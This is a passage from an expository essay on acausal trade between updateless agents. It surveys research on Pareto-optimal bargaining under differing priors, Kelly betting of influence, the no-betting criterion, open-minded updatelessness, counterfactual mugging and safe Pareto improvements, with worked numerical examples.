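In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and ran it on a simulated frozen lake, a grid that the agent crosses one square at a time. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20% chance of slipping to a neighbouring square.

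On a lake where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight moves it turned around and went to goal 1. The first party considered each success certain, while the second gave it a probability of 0.8. Each success therefore multiplied the first party's relative weight by 1.25, and eight multiplied it by about 6. On a slippery lake, the agent's first move failed. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so it lost all its weight at once, and the agent went to goal 2.

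Desai and colleagues also examined how the run would look to the losing party, which might be tempted to end the cooperation. At each step, they simulated 100 continuations in the world as that party believed it to be. On the lake with no slipping, the second party's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. The experiments are too simple to show whether real parties would keep such a deal, but they show that a party's reason to quit can appear suddenly.

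### Betting influence

Critch and his co-authors had in mind a machine that people build to serve them, but Abram Demski, who writes on decision theory, applies the theorem to acausal trade in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* (2021). He imagines a coalition of superrational agents who settle on a joint policy, perhaps acausally, and assumes that they have somehow solved the problems of bargaining and commitment races. The theorem implies that if their policy is Pareto-optimal, each member's influence over it must rise and fall with the accuracy of that member's predictions.

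Demski shows that these changes match the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet. If a winning bet returns r times the stake and wins with probability p, the formula says to stake a fraction

(pr − 1) / (r − 1).

With p = 0.8 and r = 2, a Kelly bettor stakes 60% of their money, so a bettor who starts with 1 ends with 1.6 after a win and 0.4 after a loss. Putting 80% on winning and 20% on losing, at the same odds, gives the same two results. A Kelly bettor therefore does as well as someone who spreads all their money over the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

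Suppose A and B bet influence in this way in the two-world example, starting with 0.5 each. A puts 0.4 on W1 and 0.1 on W2, and B does the reverse. If W1 is the real world, A and B share the whole pot in proportion to their stakes on W1. A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1. The theorem gives the same ratio, since 0.5 × 0.8 is four times 0.5 × 0.2.

Demski finds this puzzling, because the usual reason for Kelly betting is that one's utility grows with the logarithm of one's wealth, and utility does not usually grow that way with influence. In the cake example, a small change in Alice's weight usually makes no difference, but crossing two thirds of the total gets her the whole cake. A selfish member would ignore bets that could not affect the outcome and focus on those that could. Demski concludes that members who bet by the Kelly formula are betting for the common good, since Kelly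 betting keeps their joint policy Pareto-optimal.

The selfish reasoning and the shared policy may be closer than Demski suggests. The loser of a bet can't spend their remaining influence as they could money. That remaining weight reflects how badly they were willing to do in a world they thought unlikely. If half a cake became more valuable, Alice and Bob would each still selfishly prefer the bet before the robot looks, until half a cake was worth 27. With equal starting weights, the robot's scores switch from betting to sharing at the same value.

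### When only one party exists

The theorem also applies to disagreement about existence. In a version of the two-world example where only A exists in W1 and only B exists in W2, each controls the unit in its own world. If each still gives its own world a probability of 0.8, it already has the whole unit in the world it thinks likely, so the two have nothing to bargain over.

Suppose the priors are swapped, so that each agent thinks the other's world has a probability of 0.8. Without a deal, each expects only 0.2. If each uses its unit for the other's goals, each expects 0.8. The agents disagree as strongly as before about who exists, but they now have much to gain from a bargain.

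A Pareto-optimal policy tends to give each agent control in the worlds that its prior favours. The agents' gain from adopting it depends on who already controls those worlds. This fits the earlier finding that agents gain almost nothing from trade if each thinks that 90% of all agents are of its own type.

As in Armstrong's case of a single coin that decides which agent exists, the swap works only for updateless agents that care what happens in worlds where they do not exist. An updateless A that finds itself in W1 gives up the unit, because by its prior the policy is worth 0.8 and refusing is worth 0.2.

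### A gain or a bet

Economists usually welcome a trade that everyone involved prefers. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) argue that this shared preference is a less convincing reason to welcome the trade if it exists only because the traders' beliefs conflict. They compare two trades that look the same mathematically.

In one example, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes an apple as much as two bananas, and Bob likes a banana as much as two apples, so Alice swaps her banana for Bob's apple. In another, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third, so they bet their dollars on it. Alice and Bob are both better off after their trade, but Ann and Bill cannot both be right about the chance, and one of them will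 lose a dollar.

Gilboa and colleagues separate such cases by adding a condition to the usual test. Everyone involved must prefer the trade by their own beliefs, and there must also be a single set of probabilities by which they would all prefer it, even if nobody holds them. In one of their examples, Agnes needs $1 million for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded. She puts the chance of success at 90%, but does not want to risk her own money. Barry puts it at only 30%, but is willing to take the risk in return for half the profit. The deal would still suit both of them if they both believed Agnes's figure, so it passes as a way of sharing risk.

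The deal over W1 and W2 fails this test because, if A and B share a probability p for W1, A prefers the deal to an even split only if p is above 0.5, and B only if p is below 0.5. The exchange between agents who each exist in only one world fails for the same reason. The cake deal does even worse, since at p = 0.5 Alice and Bob would each expect 15 from it, compared with 20 from sharing.

Some acausal trades between agents with different priors succeed. In the earlier example where A paid $10 and B paid $8, they assigned different probabilities to the other being a reciprocating partner. Both would also gain if they agreed that each of them was such a partner with probability 0.5. Their trade therefore doesn't depend on the disagreement, whereas the deal over W1 and W2 does.

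Critch is interested in making agreement more likely. A party will reject a plan that it thinks is worse than its disagreement point, so if a plan could be improved for one party without making it worse for the other, leaving it unimproved needlessly risks losing the agreement. He does not offer the theorem as a guide to how people ought to share control. He told Filan that policies of this kind can have many bad outcomes, and that someone who wanted cooperation above all might exploit people's different beliefs by having them bet against each other without realising it.

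### Priors as measures of caring

The objection to bets assumes that A and B disagree about a matter of fact. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is "useless" on the view that probabilities are just part of a mathematical description of what an agent prefers. On this view, a difference in probabilities is no different from a difference in tastes. Gilboa and colleagues accept that the view is coherent but think it fits ordinary life badly, because people call each other's probabilities unreasonable and ask experts for better ones.

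Updateless agents may be an exception. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai, the originator of updateless decision theory, considers several accounts of what probabilities are. On one of them, all possible worlds are real, and an agent's probabilities represent how much it cares about each one. If A's prior assigns 0.8 to W1 and 0.2 to W2, A cares four times as much about a unit of the resource in W1 as in W2. B cares four times as much about a unit in W2, and neither is mistaken.

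The arithmetic allows this reading, because only the product of probability and utility affects what an agent chooses. Suppose that A and B both give each world a probability of 0.5. A values a unit at 1.6 in W1 and at 0.4 in W2, and B has the reverse values. An even split is then worth

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

to each. Giving A all of W1 and B all of W2 is worth 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 to each. These are the same figures as before, but the agents now have the same probabilities, so the deal passes the no-betting test. A and B are now in the same position as Alice and Bob with their fruit.

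Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes trades based on this kind of difference. In one example, Ava and Ben agree that there is a 10% chance that resources will have unusually high moral stakes. Ava would value each unit 100 times as much in that case, while Ben values it equally either way. Each has 50 units in either case. If Ben gives Ava his 50 units in the high-stakes case in return for 6 of her units in the other case, her expected value rises from 545 to about 1,040 and his rises from 50 to 50.4. Someone who saw only Ava's choices could think she values resources equally in both cases and puts the chance of high stakes at about 92%.

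Whether the reply works for an agent depends on where its prior came from. If A would change its weight for W1 after someone found an error in its physics, the weight was at least partly a belief about the facts. Dai also considers the view that some worlds are more real than others and that probabilities measure how real they are. On that view, A and B disagree about something outside themselves, so Gilboa and colleagues' objection applies again.

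The reply works less well when A and B disagree about conduct. Suppose A and B each control half of the unit in both W1 and W2. The deal requires B to give A its half in W1, and A to give B its half in W2. A expects B to comply, but B's program in fact always keeps everything. A ends up with half a unit in W1 and nothing in W2, which by its own weights is worth

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Without the deal, A would have had 0.5. A has lost by its own standards, whether its weights measure belief or concern.

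A could reply that it cares more about worlds where agents like B comply. This makes sense if "agents like B" covers several programs that exist in different worlds, because the disagreement is then about which agents exist, and the reply applies. But if B is one particular program receiving one particular input, logic determines what it does, and it does the same thing in every possible world. If B doesn't comply, there is no possible world where it does for A to care about. A could also give weight to impossible worlds, but this would not bring it any resources in the possible ones.

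The same applies to the terms of a deal. If A thinks B will accept a 60% share but B will refuse anything below 70%, caring more about some worlds than others will not make their demands compatible. Treating priors as measures of how much an agent cares about each world can answer the objection that a deal between worlds is just a bet, but it cannot correct an agent's false predictions about its partner.

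### Why the bargain has to come before the evidence

A and B can make their deal only while neither has acted on knowledge of which world is real. If both learn that they are in W1 and decide by their posteriors, B has no reason to give up its half of the unit, because A's promise about W2 is now worthless to it.

Weaker evidence can also undo the deal. Suppose A and B see evidence that is four times as likely in W1 as in W2. A's probability for W1 rises from 0.8 to about 0.94, and B's rises from 0.2 to 0.5. B now expects only 0.5 from the original deal, which is no better than an even split. A could offer B part of the unit in W1 to make the deal worthwhile again, but they would have less to share, because the original deal's total expected gain over an even split has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.44.

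Yıldız (2002) models this process formally in *Bargaining over Risky Assets*. Two people who dislike risk each own an asset that will pay an uncertain amount on a fixed date. They take turns, in some order, offering each other contracts while news about the payments arrives. Waiting does not directly hurt either of them, but as the news arrives, one side or the other stops wanting contracts that both would have accepted earlier, and by the payment date no trade is possible. Yıldız proves that if they can sign any contract they might need, including side bets on whatever they disagree about, agreeing immediately is always an equilibrium, and the outcome is Pareto-optimal.

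Without side bets, they may delay agreement. In one of Yıldız's examples, they can only buy and sell shares in the assets, and each is practically certain that the next news will favour it. One expects a utility of 4 from waiting and the other expects about 4.24. No sale they could make now offers both as much, so they wait. If they could bet on the news, with the winner taking both assets, each would expect 4.5 and they would agree immediately.

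Bargaining early can also help parties who want the same thing. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2021), in *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, consider a group of experts who have the same goals but different priors, and who must choose a treatment, such as a medical or social policy, after seeing some data. The experts could agree beforehand on how to respond to each possible result, or wait for the data and then bargain. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo assume that the experts use the Nash bargaining solution in both cases, and prove that waiting can leave them worse off whatever the truth turns out to be.

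In a constructed example, two experts have one unit of funding to divide between two projects. Project 1 works only if hypothesis 1 is true, and project 2 only if hypothesis 2 is true. A project that works yields the square root of its funding. One expert gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. They will see the result of a test that identifies the true hypothesis 80% of the time. If they don't agree, neither project gets any money.

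| When the experts bargain | Funding for the project that the test favours | Expected yield if hypothesis 1 is true | Expected yield if hypothesis 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the test | 69% | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| Before the test | 94% | 0.825 | 0.825 |

Suppose the experts wait to bargain until after the test, and it favours hypothesis 1. The first expert's probability for hypothesis 1 rises to about 0.97, but the second's rises only to about 0.31. The second expert expects less from project 1, and the Nash bargaining solution gives more weight to whichever expert expects to gain less. As a result, they respond too weakly to the test. If they bargain before the test, their positions are symmetrical and they agree to follow the result closely.

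In this case, bargaining early gives a higher expected yield under both hypotheses, so both experts would prefer it under any single probability. It is therefore more than a bet, and Gilboa and colleagues' objection does not apply. The early deal between A and B over W1 and W2 is different, because one of them gets less than half a unit whichever world is real.

Forethought has recently made a similar case for early agreements about a future with very advanced AI. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of controlling 10,000 units of resources, and the loser will have only 1. Each side's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so each would prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble. That leaves 98% of the total to bargain over. If one side's chance of winning rises to 90%, about 60% of the total is left to bargain over, and at 99% less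 than 9% is left. Both sides should expect this surplus to shrink as they learn more, because a shift towards even odds raises it less than an equal shift away lowers it.

Forethought says that none of its deals depends on disagreement over the odds. Its argument about timing assumes that both sides agree on the odds, so it supports early risk-sharing but does not cover bets such as the one over W1 and W2. Forethought also stresses that people who commit early may not yet be wise enough to choose well, and suggests limiting how much they can stake.

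Updateless agents can wait until the evidence arrives to work out what their priors would have led them to agree to, and then act on it. In the two-world example, an updateless B that finds itself in W1 still hands over its half of the unit. This could let acausal traders make bargains that ordinary agents would have to make in advance, provided that both traders are updateless and can work out the same bargain.

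### Two agents in place of one machine

Critch and Russell assume that the parties have common knowledge of each other's priors, and call this assumption "critical". Each party must know the other's prior, know that the other knows its own, and so on. Learning the other's prior must not make either party want to change its own. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo also assume that the experts' beliefs are commonly known.

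Even people who can talk may not meet this condition. Critch told Filan that whenever he has seen a disagreement persist, further discussion has uncovered some confusion or difference in information. Until then, both people had been wrong about what they disagreed on. Acausal traders cannot have that discussion, so each has to infer the other's prior from its own, and they may disagree about each other's priors as much as about anything else.

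The theorem also assumes that one machine carries out the whole deal. The parties know its policy, and it remembers everything it has seen. Once it is running, neither party has to predict what the other will do. Acausal trade involves two machines, and each carries out its own half of the deal according to its own idea of what the deal is.

Mistakes about each other's priors can then leave both worse off than if they had not traded. In the two-world example, suppose again that A and B each control half of the unit in both worlds. A gives W1 a probability of 0.8 but mistakenly thinks that B gives it 0.9, which would mean that B cares even more than A about getting the resource in W1. Under the Nash bargaining solution, A should then give B about 0.09 units in W1 in return for B's half unit in W2. B makes the opposite mistake and thinks A gives W2 a probability of 0.9, so B gives A about 0.09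 units in W2 and expects A's half unit in W1.

Neither half unit arrives. Each has given up 0.09 units in the world it thinks likely and received 0.09 in the world it thinks unlikely. By its own prior, each ends up with about 0.45, less than the 0.5 it would have had without a deal. If they had known each other's real priors, each would have expected 0.8. A single machine acting on the same mistaken priors would at least have carried out one consistent division.

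The agents must also choose the same starting weights, which the theorem doesn't specify. The choice doesn't matter much in the two-world example, because any ratio of weights between 1 to 4 and 4 to 1 gives A all of W1 and B all of W2. But if utility grows with the square root of the resource, every ratio gives a different division, so two agents who use different ratios will again be carrying out different deals. With equal weights, A gets about 94% of the unit in W1 and about 6% in W2. If A's starting weight is twice B's, A gets about 98% in W1 and 20% in W2.

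## Whether an updateless agent should revise its prior

Two agents can lose by trading if each misjudges the other's prior. A prior can also mislead an agent by omitting some kinds of counterpart, which the agent may never have thought of if it settled its policy early. An updateless agent has resolved to keep to that policy whatever it learns, but once it notices the omission, it has to decide whether to correct the prior.

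### Thinking of something new

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish being unsure about a possibility from never having thought of it. A board game player may be unsure what an opponent will do, and may also not know about a rule that is about to matter. When the player discovers the rule, their awareness grows, meaning they now conceive of a possibility that their prior had left out.

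Awareness growth differs from updating. Bayes' rule moves probability among the possibilities an agent has already considered, so it can't give any to a new one. An agent that is certain its counterpart is of type 1 or type 2 will stay certain however much it updates. If it then thinks of type 3, it needs a new prior over all three types.

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. It acts consistently over time, but the plan may be bad or even impossible to follow, for example if the newly discovered rule forbids the next move. Whenever an open-minded agent's awareness grows, it works out what prior it should have had at the outset over everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior among those consistent with what it has already done.

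The main example is a version of Chicken in which a perfect predictor moves first and Alice sees its move before choosing her own. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor responds optimally to her policy, so it swerves if she will go straight regardless of its move, and goes straight if she would then swerve. A "crazy" predictor goes straight whatever her policy. Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

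| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Go straight only if the predictor swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Giving way is better if p is above 10%. But suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to go straight whatever happens and expects a payoff of 0. Then the predictor goes straight, and it occurs to her that the predictor might be crazy. If she decides that she should have given this a prior probability of one half, her plan was worth −5 all along, and she gives way. If she decides on 5%, her plan was worth −0.5, which is still better than the −1 from giving way, so she goes straight.

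An Alice who updated would swerve in the 5% case too. A normal predictor would have foreseen her plan and swerved, so she would conclude that this one must be crazy and that going straight means a crash. The open-minded Alice may draw the same conclusion, but she still goes straight and crashes, because she judges her policy by the whole revised prior, not by her posterior.

The crazy predictor need not be irrational. Macé and colleagues suggest that a counterpart might have committed to a notion of fairness the agent had never considered. For example, an agent that knew only of the Nash bargaining solution might meet one that insisted on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

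### Taking advantage of an open mind

If Alice's revised prior would put p above 10%, a normal predictor can exploit her. It foresees that if it goes straight, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve. So it goes straight and she gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues consider a rule that avoids this, under which an agent revises its prior unless doing so would let someone take advantage of it. Under this rule, Alice always goes straight in this game, even if she now thinks half of all predictors are crazy and expects −5 from doing so. Macé and colleagues reject the rule because they think it gives too much importance to exploitation. An Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the start would also have chosen to give way, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of her too.

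A critic objected that this brings back the commitment race. An agent could behave wildly on purpose so that others think of wild agents, revise their priors and give in. The reply was that an open-minded agent rewards others only for pointing out things it would have wanted to know from the start. That seems right as long as the display affects only which types the agent considers, not how much weight it gives them. If Alice gives the wild type a probability of 5% however dramatic the display, a normal predictor gains nothing by acting wild. But if she gives every newly noticed type a probability of one half, anyone who can invent a frightening type can manipulate her.

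The critics also doubt that the agent can find the right weight. Under one popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, an agent preserves the ratios between its old probabilities. Suppose Alice gave two types of predictor 80% and 20%, and now gives a third type 20%. The rule reduces the first two to 64% and 16%, but it doesn't determine whether 20% is the right probability for the third. Some philosophers also argue that the ratios should sometimes change. If Alice realises that evolution could produce predictors who enjoy crashing, she may suspect that the types she already knew about are more aggressive than she thought. Macé and colleagues leave the choice of priors to some other theory and say it isn't clear whether there are good principles for choosing them.

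Another suggestion was for Alice to reserve some probability from the start for "something I haven't thought of". This might stop her from committing rashly, but she would still have to decide what to do once she thought of a possibility she had missed.

Logical facts make the reconstruction even harder. If Alice thinks of a mathematical statement and proves it in the same moment, she has to work out what probability she should have given it before proving it. The defence is that every decision theory that uses priors over logical facts has this problem. But the problem is worse for acausal traders, because a counterpart would have to predict Alice's reconstructed prior as well as her original one. Macé and colleagues concede that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded if others could simulate a fixed policy more easily.

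### The mugging that never ends

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski, 2024) addresses the opposite fault, a prior that contains too much. In its variant of the counterfactual mugging, Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent's prior still gives each side of the coin a probability of one half, so if the agent should pay once, it should pay every week forever.

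Demski expects that many people who would pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth week. Anyone still happy to pay can imagine that Omega used a digit of pi instead of the coin, so the other outcome was never logically possible. He admits that this example will mostly persuade people who already share his doubts, and he thinks another example is more convincing.

An updateless agent pays Omega if its prior matches the story, in which the coin is fair, Omega is honest and nothing else matters. But a realistic agent has to learn what situation it is in, so it must start with a broad prior, which includes strange worlds. Suppose its prior gives probability one half each to Earth and Lizard World, where the lizards value updating for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega. If the reward is R, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475 and a policy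 of refusing is worth 0.5 × R. The agent therefore refuses if R is more than $4,950, even when it can plainly see that it is on Earth. If Lizard World has a prior probability of only 1%, a reward of about $490,000 is enough to make the agent refuse.

One reader objected that agents that update have a similar problem, since they might believe in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski replied that such an agent can at least lower the god's probability when the evidence counts against it, whereas for an updateless agent only the prior probability matters. Another reader suggested that for every Lizard World there might be one that rewards the opposite policy, so their effects would cancel out. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem but doubts that everything cancels. He still expects that an agent with a carelessly chosen broad prior would often be influenced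 more by other worlds than by what it knows about its own.

### Counterparts that only one side believes in

An updateless agent that keeps its original prior can miss a good trade. In a hypothetical example, A and B can each give up 2 units to give the other 10. Both have seen enough to know that the other exists and will reciprocate, so A would gain 8 units by trading. But A's original prior gave probability 0.99 to the world it shares with B and 0.01 to a world where an agent called L gives A 2,000 units if A's policy is never to help agents like B. By that prior, trading is worth 0.99 × 8 = 7.92 units and refusing is worth 0.01 × 2,000 = 20, so A refuses.

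An updateless A therefore refuses to trade, even though the evidence has ruled out L's world. B's prior never gave L any weight, so from B's perspective A is giving up 8 units for no one's benefit. If B uses its own prior to predict A, B does its favour and gets nothing back. If B knows about L, it can still get A to trade, but only by offering a favour worth more than about 22 units.

Open-mindedness in the first sense does not help here, because it only adds possibilities to a prior, and A would have to drop one or at least stop acting on it.

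### Learning after a delay

Demski defines two conditions under which an updateless agent would eventually stop acting on worlds it isn't in. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior and Pₙ be that prior updated on the agent's first n observations.

Under *Eventual Learning*, the agent acts at each time t as an updateless agent with the prior P_f(t). The number f(t) can lag far behind t, but it must grow without limit, so the agent eventually updates on every observation.

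*Learning-UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory) requires that for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by Pₙ. This includes the original prior, P₀, so the agent's decisions must eventually be best by both P₀ and each later prior. That is impossible in the endless mugging, because paying every week is best by P₀, while refusing is best by any prior that takes the tails result into account. An ordinary updateless agent can therefore meet this condition only if its prior limits how long one world can influence what the agent should do in another.

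An agent can satisfy Eventual Learning by updating on each observation 52 weeks after making it. In the endless mugging, such an agent pays 52 times and then stops. Under its original prior and ignoring discounting, this is worth 52 × $4,950 = $257,400. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because it would never have updated on the latest toss. It would also have had time to learn that Omega is honest and that the coins are fair.

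Demski considers the objection that an agent that updates at all has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. He answers that nobody has proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either, and that an agent with a bad prior might well see the problem and want to fix it. His point is that people are still working out which prior they should have, not that Eventual Learning is a rule of rationality. If they were building an AI system and had narrowed the human prior to two candidates, they would want the system to find out which was right.

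One reader thought an ordinary updateless system could do this by adopting the policy of finding out what is valuable and then acting accordingly. Demski agrees that it sometimes can. Suppose a system gives even odds to two hypotheses, that only puppies are valuable and that only rainbows are. It can produce 90 units of value by making puppies if the first is true, or 100 by making rainbows if the second is. It expects 95 units if it learns which is valuable and makes that, but only 50 if it always makes rainbows, so it chooses to learn.

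Now suppose that, under each hypothesis, what the system makes in the other world also matters. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while making puppies in one world and rainbows in the other is still worth 95. The system therefore makes rainbows even after discovering that it is in the puppy world. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Trades between possible worlds depend on agents who care what happens outside their own world, so an agent that makes these trades can't simply remove all such hypotheses from its prior.

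Learning after a delay also costs an acausal trader something. In the earlier example where only A exists in W1 and only B exists in W2, each agent thought the other's world had a probability of 0.8, and each gained by promising its resources to the other. Suppose that whichever world is real yields one unit a year for ten years. If both agents keep the deal throughout, each expects 8 units, compared with 2 if there is no deal. If both update after four years on which world they are in, each gives away four units and keeps six, so each expects

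0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4.

The delay preserves part of the trade. A counterpart in the same world that sends no signal does better, because no observation ever rules it out.

### Whether revision brings agents together

Suppose A gives odds of 4 to 1 that a distant agent repays favours, and B gives odds of 1 to 4. Both then think of a third type, which repays only agents that share its idea of fairness, and both give it 20%. If they keep their old ratios for the first two types, A gives 64% to the type that repays favours and 16% to the type that doesn't, while B gives them 16% and 64%.

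| Type of agent | A's revised prior | B's revised prior |
|---|---|---|
| Repays favours | 64% | 16% |
| Takes favours and returns none | 16% | 64% |
| Repays only those who share its idea of fairness | 20% | 20% |

Revision has given their priors common support, since they now consider the same three possibilities. Their priors still differ because they disagree about the first two possibilities exactly as before.

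Common support still helps, since a large enough benefit can then outweigh even a very low probability, but acausal traders can't count on reaching it. Alice thought of crazy predictors because one drove straight at her, but agents in separate universes never observe each other's actions. Each has to think of the missing types by itself, and they may think of different types or in a different order. A new type can also create a disagreement. Two drivers who know only of normal predictors will both resolve to go straight. If they then think of crazy predictors, and one driver assigns them a probability of 5% and the other 50%, the first will keep its policy and the second will abandon it.

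Two agents would move closer to agreement if they discovered the same principles for setting priors. Macé and colleagues want open-minded agents to be able to revise their priors based on such principles too, and Demski thinks some priors may be correct in some sense. Whether revision leads to agreement therefore depends on whether such principles exist and whether very different agents would find them.

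### Making the clash less costly

Agents can also leave the disagreement in place and limit the damage it does. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) asked whether people who send representatives to play a game for them could all do better without assigning probabilities to how the representatives would play. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to everyone's strategies that leaves nobody worse off, whatever strategies they started with, and sometimes leaves someone better off.

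For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over some territory could agree to a lottery that gives each country the same chance of getting it as it would have of winning the war. This version requires agreement about the odds, which agents with different priors may not have. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) describes an alternative called a surrogate goal. An agent arranges for its successor to care about something new that the agent itself doesn't care about. Others can then threaten the new goal, and carrying out the threat doesn't harm the original one.

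*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that do have probabilities and act through programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting for their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. Each employer is confident that the other's program will give way to a firm demand, so each submits a program that insists on that employer's favourite slot, and both get 0 even though the programs can read each other's code.

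The remedy is a program that renegotiates. It works in four steps:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it does what it would have done anyway.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their original strategies.
3. Each program names a set of outcomes that it would accept and that are at least as good for both sides as that result. The set can depend on how the other program chooses its own.
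4. If the sets overlap, the programs carry out an outcome from the overlap that is Pareto-optimal within it. If not, the original result stands.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to use a program of this kind that guarantees it a minimum payoff, provided the other player does the same. The minimum is the player's lowest payoff across all Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the meeting example, it is 1 for each employer, the same payoff each gets from slot 3.

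The guarantee also applies to the earlier division of 100 units, where B could use at most 60 and war left both agents at −50. An outcome there is Pareto-optimal only if the agents use all the units, so renegotiation would raise A from −50 to at least 40 and B from −50 to at least 0, however far apart their ideas of fairness were. The rule that reduced both sides' shares when their demands overlapped could leave them with nothing if they disagreed enough.

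A player can offer to accept this minimum without weakening its position. The offer adds only outcomes in which the other player gets no more than its own minimum or no more than it would have got anyway. The other player therefore does no better by being stubborn than by giving in completely, so it has no reason to become more stubborn in the hope of receiving the offer.

The minimum can be well below what the players could have had. If A gets 40 and B gets 0, 60 units go to waste, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that under some beliefs, players have no reason to go beyond the minimum. The guarantee also doesn't help when a trade fails to happen. Suppose A and B can each spend $10 to give the other $30. In one Pareto-optimal outcome, only A pays and ends up at −$10. In another, the same happens to B. The guaranteed minimum is therefore −$10 for each, which is worse than the $0 they would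 get by never trading.

### What the players must believe

The proof relies on two main assumptions about beliefs. First, each player is certain that a counterpart that doesn't renegotiate will treat a renegotiating program exactly as it would have treated the original strategy. Second, each player is certain that if it adds the extra outcomes to its set, a counterpart that does renegotiate will either not respond or respond only by adding some of the same outcomes to its own set. The argument for both is that a counterpart would gain nothing by punishing the player for its offer. The proof shows only that the offer does no harm to the player who makes it, so the players must also prefer to renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way.

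DiGiovanni reports two weaknesses in this argument. First, agents that fear exploitation may avoid examining each other closely and respond only to crude signs, such as whether a counterpart renegotiates at all. They might then bargain harder against counterparts that do. Second, the published program offers the minimum to every counterpart that renegotiates, even one that has raised its demands, so a counterpart has little to lose by raising them. Withholding the offer from counterparts that raise their demands looks like a straightforward fix, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed that it works.

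Agents may also demand more because they know that a clash will now do less harm. DiGiovanni therefore expects counterparts to insist on some form of independence. One form requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its counterpart renegotiates. A stricter form requires the demand to be what the agent would have chosen if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not renegotiate. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% with that knowledge, satisfies only the first. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether agents need the stricter form.

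The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists later work from 2026 on why an agent might still refuse. It might want to demand more or signal that it is aggressive, or the two sides might favour different improvements. Another post there argues that researchers should ask which beliefs would make agents accept, instead of assuming that agents reach an equilibrium. This approach suits acausal traders, who have no obvious way to reach an equilibrium if their priors differ.

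### Agents who cannot read each other's code

Agents who never interact would have to predict each other's programs, including what those programs would have done against other opponents. Otherwise an agent can't tell whether its counterpart has raised its demands. The improvement is safe only if both sides switch to the new outcome. If A calls off its punishment because it expects B to do the same, and B doesn't, A still suffers B's punishment.

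The agents would also have to know each other's payoffs, which the proof assumes. A surrogate goal might reduce how much they need to predict, since DiGiovanni suggests that counterparts could check the change of goal without checking everything the agent would have done. In an acausal trade, though, a counterpart would also have to predict the new goal. If it didn't, it would keep threatening the old one.

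Another assumption is that the agents commit independently. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) explains that each agent must either think its own commitment is negligible evidence about what the others will commit to, or ignore such evidence. This conflicts directly with evidential cooperation, which relies on that evidence. Trade by simulation has a related problem, because if B chooses its program after predicting A's, the two have not committed independently. DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests the main argument holds without this assumption, but that this needs a more precise check.

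If agents could meet these conditions, disagreement about existence would matter much less for renegotiation than for an exchange of favours. An agent that does a favour gives something up even if its counterpart doesn't exist. Promising to renegotiate means giving up almost nothing unless there is a counterpart to renegotiate with, so an agent could have reason to promise even if it thought the counterpart very unlikely to exist. The promise could also cover types the agent had never thought of, because its program checks only whether the other program renegotiates. But the agent would have to think of the new type and work out that type's values before it could name any acceptable outcomes.

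## Bargaining through intermediaries and among hypotheses

An agent that is certain its counterpart does not exist has no reason to trade with it. Garrabrant (2016), in *Transitive negotiations with counterfactual agents*, points out that the two may still be able to trade through a third agent that is less certain.

### An agent known not to exist

Garrabrant's example is a counterfactual mugging in which the millionth digit of pi replaces the coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $1. If it is even, Omega pays $1,000, provided it predicts a payment in the odd case. Garrabrant treats the agents in the two cases as different agents, here called Odd and Even. Odd's memory contains a proof that the digit is odd, and Even's contains a proof that it is even. The digit is in fact odd, so Even does not exist, and Omega does not simulate it.

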